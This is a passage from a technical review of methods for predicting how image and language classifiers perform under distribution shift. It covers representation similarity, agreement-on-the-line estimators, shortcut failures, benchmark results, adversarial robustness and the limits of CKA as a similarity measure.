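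Their two main markers come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds. One projects the clouds onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions and finds the smallest number at which they remain separable at least half the time. For P classes, this number is

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies that matter for classification. R is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a model compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D halves N, so compact classes are easier to tell apart.

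A low dimension can also be a bad sign. Chou and colleagues found that models with a lower effective dimension and utility did worse when transferred to new classes. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and all the models were more than 99% accurate on the training images and 88 to 95% accurate on the test images. They then trained linear probes on the frozen representations to recognise classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 accuracy was a weak and inconsistent guide to performance on these new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that the models with compressed representations had kept too few features besides those that separate the original ten classes.

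They next applied the markers to 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with the higher dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction if the two markers disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error. The detailed results contain predictions for 14 architectures. Across nine datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions, 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were right.

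Chou and colleagues compare this with 37% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That comparison makes the markers look better than they are, because always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, eight of which are RegNet variants. Their whole advantage over always choosing the older weights comes from the remaining architecture, a Wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of nine datasets. On the three vision transformers, the markers were right in only 12 of 27 cases. Other markers, including simpler measures of dimension, were right in 62 to 76% of cases.

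These tests all involve new classes and a newly trained probe. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes and corrupted the images with noise, fog or blur-like changes, the pattern disappeared, and ordinary test accuracy became the best predictor, though not a reliable one. A hospital that uses an existing classifier to look for the same diseases in images from a different scanner is closer to the case with corrupted images.

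### Layers that stop changing the representation

Comparing layers within one network avoids having to pair images from different domains. Both layers receive the same inputs, so CKA applies directly, and one can compute it separately on the old and new data. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) does this with convolutional networks that estimate properties of the universe, such as its density of matter, from maps in CAMELS, a collection of cosmological simulations. Two of the simulation programs in CAMELS, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, model the same physics differently, so a network trained on maps from one can fail on maps from the other.

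The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. A network trained on IllustrisTNG's maps of gas temperature had an R² of 0.99 for the density of matter and 0.98 for how strongly matter clumps together. On SIMBA's maps, its scores fell to 0.16 and −10.61. A network trained on SIMBA's maps of total matter kept its scores of 0.99 and 0.98 when tested on IllustrisTNG.

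Gondhalekar and colleagues then computed CKA between every pair of layers in each network, using 50 maps. In the network that failed, the layers were much more similar to each other on the new maps than on the old ones, as if most of them passed their input on almost unchanged. In the robust network, the early and late layers still differed clearly on the new maps, and the overall pattern of similarity was about the same as on the old ones.

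High similarity between layers is therefore a bad sign, whereas high similarity between domains counts as a good sign in the circuit alignment score. Both results can hold because a network can process old and new data the same way while changing the representation a lot from layer to layer.

This check suits the hospital's situation better than the circuit score because it needs only a finished model and unlabelled images. But the evidence is one failure and one success, and the two cases also use different maps and opposite directions of transfer. Gondhalekar and colleagues note that the shift appears smaller for the maps of total matter, so the similarity between layers might reflect the size of the shift rather than the loss of accuracy. For instance, large differences in brightness among the new temperature maps could raise CKA between all layers even if the network did not rely on brightness.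 Separating the two explanations would require a large shift that a network handles well, or a small one on which it fails.

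## Agreement between predictions instead of representations

Prediction agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, is a simpler alternative to representation similarity. Like representation similarity, it needs no correct labels, but it doesn't require choosing a layer or an invariance. A representation measure is therefore worth using only if it predicts accuracy better than agreement does.

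Agreement alone is a poor measure of accuracy. Two models that are both 71% accurate could agree on as few as 42% of inputs, if they never err on the same one, or on all of them, if they always make the same mistakes. The best-known method based on agreement instead uses the change in agreement between the old data and the new. It builds on a regularity researchers had already found in accuracy.

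### Accuracy on the line

In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images. But on a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy, the models lay almost on a straight line. Miller and colleagues later found such lines for many other distribution shifts and called the pattern accuracy-on-the-line.

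The line usually fits better after a probit transform. The transform replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33, so the scale is stretched near 0% and 100%.

A developer who knew the slope and intercept of the line could estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy alone, but finding those two values seems to require OOD labels.

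Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way around this in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They took pairs of neural networks and plotted each pair's OOD agreement against its in-distribution agreement, again after a probit transform. The agreements of pairs lay on a line when, and only when, the accuracies of single models did. In those cases, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

They used 50 networks for ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set, and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. The table shows some of the fitted lines. R² measures how well a line fits, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

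| New data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test images) | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test images) | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (new test images) | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.995 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
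| fMoW (satellite images, later years and other regions) | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in other places) | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from another hospital) | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

The match does not arise simply because the models are accurate. A model's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy, but Baek and colleagues found the same pattern for pairs of bad models. The match also seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other types of model had accuracies on the same line as the networks, but their agreements followed a different line.

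### From agreement to an estimate

The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled in-distribution data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the old data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b), where Φ reverses the probit transform.

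Suppose the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6, and a model is 90% accurate in-distribution. Its transformed accuracy is 1.28, so the line gives a transformed accuracy under shift of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55. Reversing the transform gives an estimated accuracy under shift of about 71%.

ALine-S uses the same slope and intercept for every model, so it ranks models by their in-distribution accuracy whenever the slope is positive. Unlike representation similarity, it also estimates their accuracy under distribution shift, but it cannot distinguish between models with the same in-distribution accuracy. For example, it would give almost the same estimate for all 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS.

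The second version, ALine-D, also uses how much each model agrees with the others on the new data. For models 1 and 2, it sets the average of their transformed OOD accuracies equal to

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · [average of Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracies) − Φ⁻¹(in-distribution agreement)].

Suppose both models are 90% accurate in-distribution and agree on 92% of the old images. According to the line above, they should agree on about 75% of the new images. If they agree on 80% instead, the formula gives 0.842 + 0.9 × (1.282 − 1.405) = 0.731, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 77% instead of 71%. Each pair provides one such equation, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations, which requires at least three models.

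Baek and colleagues compared both versions with several other estimators. Naive agreement uses the agreement on the new data as the estimate of accuracy. ATC uses labelled in-distribution data to set a threshold on a model's confidence, then estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs above that threshold. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| New data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Naive agreement |
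| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell images from other batches) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

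ALine-D did only slightly better than ATC on most shifts where the agreements lay on a line. ATC was less accurate for weak models, while ALine-D did about equally well for weak and strong ones. ALine-D's larger error on CIFAR-10.2 comes from a mismatch between the accuracy line and the agreement line, which was statistically significant only on that dataset. Both lines fit almost perfectly, but for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy line gives 76% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line gives 80%.

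The method's main attraction is that users can check without any labels whether it is likely to work. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, they would have seen from the poor fit of the agreement line that its estimates might be unreliable. ALine-D still had smaller errors than ATC on these two datasets, though on iWildCam a model's average confidence was a slightly better estimate than ALine-D's, with an error of 4.46 points.

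A hospital with one finished classifier lacks the other models the method needs. Baek and colleagues found that versions of one network saved at different points in its training could be used instead, with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. The hospital would have to get these saved versions from the developer, and in-distribution images to compare them on.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

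This method is harder to apply to foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets and then fine-tune for particular tasks. Fine-tuning changes these models only slightly, so several fine-tuned copies of one model may make the same mistakes. The lines match only if agreement falls along with accuracy after a shift, which requires the models to make sufficiently different errors.

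*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: giving the new output layer different random starting weights, changing the order of the training examples, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data. The paper applied each method to CLIP, training only a linear probe on top, and to the language models GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, fine-tuning all weights.

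Only giving the copies different starting weights for the output layer reliably made the two lines match. With the other two methods, the agreement line was close to the diagonal, so the copies agreed almost as much on the new data as on the old. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so these figures are not comparable with the percentage points above.

| New data | Different output layers | Different order | Different subsets |
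| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10C (CLIP) | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs, after training on MNLI) | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The source of diversity did not have this effect on networks trained from scratch, probably because long training makes them diverge regardless of the source.

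The study also combined language models that were pretrained on different text datasets before fine-tuning. Their accuracies and agreements still lay on matching lines for question answering and text classification. Earlier work found that image models with different pretraining data can differ in OOD accuracy even when their in-distribution accuracy is the same, so a mixed pool of image models may not lie on one line.

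### Why accuracies lie on a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the accuracy line from the similarity of models' errors. Earlier work by Mania and others had shown that two ImageNet models are right or wrong together about 25 percentage points more often than if they erred independently. Mania and Sra turn this into a condition on the "dominance probability", the probability that the less accurate of two models is right on an input while the more accurate one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

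Their argument is simplest if the dominance probability is zero. Then a better model gets everything right that a worse one does, and some more. If three models have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%, all three are right on the same 60% of inputs, the two better ones are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on a further 10%. If a shift changes the frequency of both 10% slices by the same factor, the two gaps in accuracy stay equal, so the three points lie on a line.

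If the factors differ, the middle model moves off the line. Suppose one slice grows to 12% and the other shrinks to 8%. The middle model is then 12 points above the weakest, while the line between the other two would put it 10 points above, so it is off by 2 points. More generally, if a shift can shrink any slice by at most a fraction δ₁ or enlarge it by at most a fraction δ₂, the middle model's distance from the line is at most

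(δ₁ + δ₂)(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁),

where μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the in-distribution accuracies in increasing order. With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.2, this gives the 2 points of the example. The full theorem adds small terms for changes that are not proportional to a slice's size. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, with dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, Mania and Sra calculate that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three models.

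Neither similar errors nor a mild shift is enough on its own. If the dominance probability is zero but the shift is large, models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% could have accuracies of 50, 90 and 90% after the shift. If their errors are independent but the shift is as mild as the one to ImageNetV2, they could have accuracies of 65, 57 and 83%.

The theory also explains how a model might deviate from the line. CLIP was the only model in this early work with clearly higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 than the line predicted. It learned from 400 million captioned images, and Mania and Sra guess that its errors are unlike those of earlier models.

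Two straight segments fit the ImageNetV2 results almost as well as the probit transform does. The transform raised the R² of a single line from 0.988 to 0.998, and the two segments reached 0.997 without it. Mania and Sra suspect that the probit curve fits so well because it happens to run close to the limits that their theory sets.

The derivation covers only accuracy, so it does not explain why agreement should have the same slope. Similar errors help keep accuracies on a line, but if the models also give the same wrong answers, agreement stays high when accuracy falls. Two models that both misclassify an image can still disagree about it when there are many classes, but when there are only two, they must give the same wrong answer.

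### When models share a shortcut

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied shifts that change the proportions of two groups of images. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 models, typically with 90% of the images from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and tested them on an even mixture of both. In three datasets, the training data contained a shortcut. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, while the minority group had the reverse. In the other three datasets, the minority group was rare but group and label were not linked.

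After the probit transform, accuracy on the majority and minority groups followed a straight line when there was no shortcut, but still followed a curve when there was one. Over part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. In a controlled test with 10,000 training images, Liang and colleagues strengthened the shortcut while keeping the size of each group and class fixed, and this made the curve more bent.

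Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on the datasets without a shortcut. On the datasets with a shortcut, agreement followed a separate curve above the accuracy curve, so estimates of accuracy based on it would be systematically too high. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on the same shortcut, which leads them to misclassify the same images.

A constructed example shows how large the overestimate can be. Two models sort photographs into two classes. The background indicates the correct class for every photograph in the majority group and the wrong class for every photograph in the minority group. Both models classify the same 60% of photographs by background. On the other 40%, each model is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other.

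| Group | Accuracy of each model | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 98% | 96.2% |
| Minority | 38% | 96.2% |
| Training mixture (90% majority) | 92% | 96.2% |
| New mixture (50% majority) | 68% | 96.2% |

Agreement is the same everywhere, because the models follow the background whether or not it indicates the correct label. In a larger pool whose models differ only in their error rates on the other 40%, each pair would still agree as often on the new data as on the old. The agreement line would be exactly the diagonal, and both versions of ALine would estimate 92% accuracy on the new mixture when the true accuracy is 68%. ALine-D uses each model's own agreement, but this would not help because that agreement is inflated too.

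### What the unlabelled data can reveal

The check that Baek and colleagues recommend would not catch this failure. In the example, the agreements and the accuracies each lie on a perfect line, but the accuracy line is 24 points lower. A diagonal agreement line could mean that the shift is harmless or that the models keep making the same errors, as the fine-tuned copies of CLIP did when only the order of their training examples differed.

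A user with real data may get some warning without labels, because the agreements also curved on the datasets of Liang and colleagues. However, the curve was most visible when they plotted the majority group against the minority group, which requires knowing each image's group. It was harder to see in the mixtures that a user would have. Even a clear curve would show only that the linear estimate is suspect, not how far accuracy has fallen.

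*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) makes a more general argument about the limits of unlabelled data. Several rules for the correct labels can fit the same training labels. A learner that sees only those labels produces the same model whichever rule is correct, so the model's outputs on any number of unlabelled inputs are also the same. For example, if every cow in the training data stands on grass, "cow" and "grass" both fit the labels. A pool of models makes the same predictions on photographs of cows on sand under either rule, so the agreement between the models is the same, but their accuracy depends on which rule is correct. Any estimate of accuracy from unlabelled data therefore has to assume something about how models err.

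### Tests since 2025

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive independent test, with 10 estimators, 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 models. For each dataset, it reports Spearman's correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracy. The agreement method's correlation exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other estimator's, while ATC's did so on 19. The mean correlation was 0.67 for agreement and 0.68 for ATC.

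Agreement varied widely between shifts. It was 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.991 on CIFAR-10C and 0.979 on RxRx1. It was only 0.473 on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, and 0.162 on CelebA, where models learn to associate blond hair with women and are tested on blond men.

The correlations were negative in the two tests closest to the hospital's problem, so models with higher estimates tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17, with tissue images from another hospital, and −0.530 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The CheXpert test is extreme because it includes only women who were ill, a group on which models do badly, whereas a hospital's own X-rays would be more mixed. But testing on a single class does not by itself make the method fail. When Yu and colleagues tested each of the seven classes in PACS separately, agreement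 still had correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

The 10 estimators do not include plain in-distribution accuracy, so it is unclear how much of agreement's success on datasets such as ImageNetV2 comes from models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually being more accurate under shift too.

Banerjee and colleagues tested circuit alignment on three of the same datasets, which allows a rough comparison with representation similarity. The first two columns come from Yu and colleagues, and the others come from the circuit study, which used different models.

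| Dataset | Agreement | ATC | Circuit alignment | Validation accuracy | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Office-Home | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Agreement did much better than CKA on PACS and Office-Home but slightly worse on DomainNet. It had the advantage of using unlabelled images from the new domain, whereas CKA compared only the training domains. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same models and unlabelled images.

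*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators, including those based on agreement, become unreliable after a shift because all their evidence comes from the model under evaluation. Agreement uses several models, but the objection still applies if they all learned the same bias from the same data. The paper adds a foundation model that generalises well across domains as a guide, which could expose a shortcut that the other models use and the foundation model does not.

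A small labelled sample avoids the problem of shared errors. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* notes that the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy does not depend on the model or the distribution. By a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality), labelling about 185 randomly chosen X-rays would give the hospital an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability, and labelling about 740 would bring it within 5 points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines labels with unlabelled data.

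## Similar representations with different predictions

Models with similar representations do not always give similar answers, so comparing their predictions is still necessary. The clearest example comes from adversarially robust image classifiers, trained to resist small changes to an image that would make an ordinary network fail.

### Adversarial training

Someone who attacks a network f looks for the change δ to an image x that increases the loss L the most, within a limit ε on the size of the change:

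δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Adversarial training carries out this attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. With ε = 3, the pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which range from 0 to 1, typically change by less than 0.01.

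*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) lists the accuracies of many such models. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 26.0% after an attack with ε = 0.25. After adversarial training with the same ε, the figures were 74.1% and 67.4%. Training against stronger attacks reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs further, to 62.8% at ε = 3.

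### The claim that robust networks converge

According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained for the same task learn the same features. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) argues that common similarity measures exaggerate how far this is true of ordinary networks, because different features often occur in the same image. In a blog post about the work, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), Jones gives the example of one network that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Both respond to the same photographs, so CKA, one of these measures, rates them as similar. For the same reason, CKA would rate a network that detects cows as similar to one that detects grass.

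To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used image inversion:

1. They choose a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from another class, such as a toucan.
2. They alter the seed by gradient descent until network A represents it almost as it represents the target.
3. They repeat this for many pairs of images and compute the CKA between networks A and B on the altered images.

If network A detects only tails, the toucan gains a tail but no ears, so network B's ear detector does not respond. Across nine ImageNet architectures, Jones and colleagues report an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower values on inverted images. Similarity between architectures rose as the networks became more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture, which became known as the modified universality hypothesis.

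Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently proposed the same kind of measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures scored as highly similar in the last hidden layer.

The test itself may account for part of this trend. Klabunde and colleagues show that inverted images from an ordinary network look almost identical to the seed, so a nearly invisible change is enough to make the network respond to the seed as it would to a cat. Other networks may not respond to that change. Adversarial training removes this weakness, which could raise similarity on inverted images even if the networks used the same features as before.

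### Predictions that do not converge

Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with more measures and datasets, and also compared predictions. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, four on ImageNet100 (a subset with 100 of its classes), and seven on CIFAR-10. The values of ε were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for all three datasets, plus 3 for ImageNet and ImageNet100. They compared the last hidden layers of pairs of networks trained on the same data with the same ε.

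They compared representations using linear CKA, Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap with 10 neighbours, and representation topology divergence (RTD), which compares features of shape such as clusters and loops. They compared predictions using agreement and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table shows how the results changed as robustness increased.

| What they compared | Ordinary images | Inverted images |
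| --- | --- | --- |
| Representations, ImageNet | more similar on all four measures | more similar |
| Representations, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10 | significant trend only for neighbour overlap | more similar |
| Predictions | average agreement fell | agreement rose |

The 2022 claim about representations therefore held on ImageNet for CKA and other measures, although some showed lower similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported. The claim mostly failed on ordinary images from the other two datasets. ImageNet100 networks were already similar without adversarial training, and CIFAR-10 networks were not very similar at any level of adversarial training. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers. Their accuracies ranged from 57% to 86% at ε = 1, which may have made their representations less similar.

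Predictions on ordinary images did not converge for any dataset on which the study draws this conclusion. Differences in accuracy make some disagreement unavoidable. At ε = 3, the least accurate ImageNet network was right on 53.1% of images and the most accurate on 69.7%, so the two must disagree on at least 16.6%. For the same two architectures without adversarial training, the minimum is 8.1%. But Klabunde and colleagues found that average agreement was far below the maximum possible given the networks' accuracies.

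The fall in agreement is less striking given that accuracy also fell. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 without adversarial training have accuracies of 75.8% and 77.4%, so they must agree on at least 53% of images. At ε = 3, their accuracies are 62.8% and 66.1%, and the minimum agreement is 29%. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement rose relative to the range between the minimum and maximum, though they consider the minimum unrealistic. The stronger evidence against universality is that robust networks with similar representations still often disagreed.

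Such disagreement limits how accurate the networks can be. When two networks give different labels, at most one is right. If they agree on a share A of the images, their average accuracy is at most (1 + A)/2. Two classifiers that disagree on a third of a hospital's X-rays cannot average more than about 83% accuracy, even if their CKA is close to 1.

### Higher similarity where predictions differ

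Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the overall scores hid images that the networks represent differently. For each pair of networks at ε = 3, they split the ImageNet photographs into those that both networks labeled the same and those that they labeled differently. If differences in representation caused the disagreements, similarity should have been clearly lower in the second group.

CKA, Procrustes and RTD instead gave higher similarity for the images on which the networks disagreed. Neighbour overlap was lower for these images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten.

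Similar representations can lead to different labels when a classifier's output layer relies on a small difference between them. Suppose two networks each represent a photograph by two numbers, the first of which varies much more between photographs than the second. One network produces (20, 0.3) and the other (20, −0.3), so the cosine similarity of the two vectors is about 0.9996. If both output layers ignore the first number and multiply the second by 5, the scores are 1.5 and −1.5. With a standard logistic output, one network gives "cow" a probability of 82% and the other 18%.

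An output layer can thus give a large weight to a low-variance direction that barely affects CKA, as the test with deleted BERT components also showed.

Two networks can also make different predictions for a photograph that they represent identically, because their output weights differ. If both represent it as (20, 0.3), output weights of (0, 5) give a score of 1.5, while weights of (−0.1, 5) give −0.5.

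These examples explain why similarity need not be lower for the disagreeing images, but not why it was higher. Klabunde and colleagues leave that question open. Uncorrected CKA is biased upward on small samples, which could have raised the score for the disagreeing images if they were the smaller group.

### New output layers on the same representations

To find out whether the output layers caused the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues removed them from the ImageNet networks with ε = 3. They trained a new linear probe on each network's frozen representation for 30 passes through the standard training set.

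The probes agreed with each other more often than the original output layers of either the robust or the ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included the weak probe on ResNet-18. The probes were less accurate than the original robust classifiers, which would usually reduce agreement.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original output layers had too little time to converge. Earlier work found that layers near the input converge first, so the output layer may receive a stable representation only late in training. But the probes also lost some robustness, which suggests another explanation. They were trained on ordinary images instead of the adversarial images used for the original output layers, and this change alone might have raised agreement.

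The experiment shows that these representations shared enough information to allow more consistent predictions, but not that those predictions were more often right. All these tests used images like those in training, or images derived from them by inversion, so none measured accuracy after a natural distribution shift.

### Changing CKA without changing predictions

Two networks can also behave alike although their representations look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* for an operation they call subset translation. It moves some of the points in a representation by the same distance in the same direction and leaves the rest in place. The move doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are zero along that direction.

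In the example with cows and camels, suppose a network represents each photograph by four uncorrelated features with variance 1. One is the animal's shape, which is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and half of the photographs show cows. The output layer uses only shape. A second network is identical except that it adds a constant c to the fourth feature of every cow. The output layer gives this feature a weight of zero, so all predictions stay the same. The CKA between the two networks, however, is

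CKA = (c² + 16)/(2c² + 16).

It falls from 1 to 0.83 at c = 2, 0.67 at c = 4 and 0.54 at c = 10, and approaches 0.5 as c grows further.

The theorem gives the limit for any representation. Let ρ be the share of points that stay in place, m their average position, and x a point in the original, centred representation. As the distance of the move grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

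ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², and the λᵢ are the variances in the principal directions. It equals the number of directions if variance is spread evenly over them, and 1 if all the variance lies in a single direction. In the example, ρ is 0.5, ‖m‖² is 1, E‖x‖² is 4 and D is 4, which gives the limit of 0.5.

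The limit exists because the gap between moved and unmoved points eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the altered representation. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original representation separated the same two groups. It can be very low if the change affects only one outlier. With 10,000 images and a D of 25, moving a single image of average length far enough would reduce CKA to about 0.0005.

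Davari and colleagues also tried this on a network's last hidden layer, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They moved the representations of one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image's representation also reduced CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

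In another experiment, they retrained a CIFAR-10 network to produce chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as different as possible. In the last hidden layer of the network with similar layers, training had moved part of one class away from the rest, although they had not specified this kind of change, called subset translation.

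High CKA did not reliably indicate useful features either. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and one with random weights. The networks' early layers had high CKA but very different filters, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

### Why one function allows many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the relation between representation and function exactly in a linear network with two layers. The network computes

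h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, h the hidden representation and ŷ the output. The network has no nonlinear steps and learns by minimising squared error. Its hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower.

One can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and compensate in the next layer:

W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

If the weights W₁ and W₂ of a two-layer linear network are replaced with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, their product is still W₂W₁, so the network gives the same output for every input. But the inner product of two hidden representations changes from h₁ᵀh₂ to h₁ᵀQᵀQh₂, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only if Q is a rotation or reflection. For example, if the hidden layer has two uncorrelated features with equal variance, stretching the first by a factor of 10 reduces the CKA between the original and stretched representations from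 1 to 0.71 without changing any output.

Mean CCA would still be 1, but the full result of Braun and colleagues goes further. They divide the directions in input space into those that matter for the task, those that vary in the training data but don't matter, and those that do not occur in the training data. For any network with the lowest possible training error, the hidden representations of the training inputs X, now with one column per input, have the form

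H = Q√S VᵀX + ΓPX.

V contains the relevant directions, S contains their strengths, and P selects the irrelevant variation. Q can be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinguishable. Γ can also vary freely, as long as the next layer can cancel any irrelevant variation that interferes with the output. Two networks can therefore carry different irrelevant information, which CCA would count as a difference.

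To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved its task of linking items to their places in a hierarchy.

The opposite case is easier to construct. Two networks with the same W₁ but different W₂ have identical hidden representations and compute different functions. For example, reversing the sign of W₂ reverses the sign of every output but leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so no comparison of hidden layers can detect the difference.

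### Robust inputs and robust weights

Robustness to random input noise does not remove this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that such noise adds an expected error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product of the two layers. Their theorem does not cover adversarial attacks, but resistance to attacks on the input also depends only on the function from input to output. Adversarial robustness alone therefore cannot force two networks to have the same representation. If robust ImageNet networks do converge, part of the cause must be how training reaches them.

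Noise in the weights has a different effect, because an error in W₂ changes the output more when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ changes it more when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is smallest for networks that minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². All these networks have the same inner products between the hidden representations of the training inputs, so the CKA between any two of them is 1.

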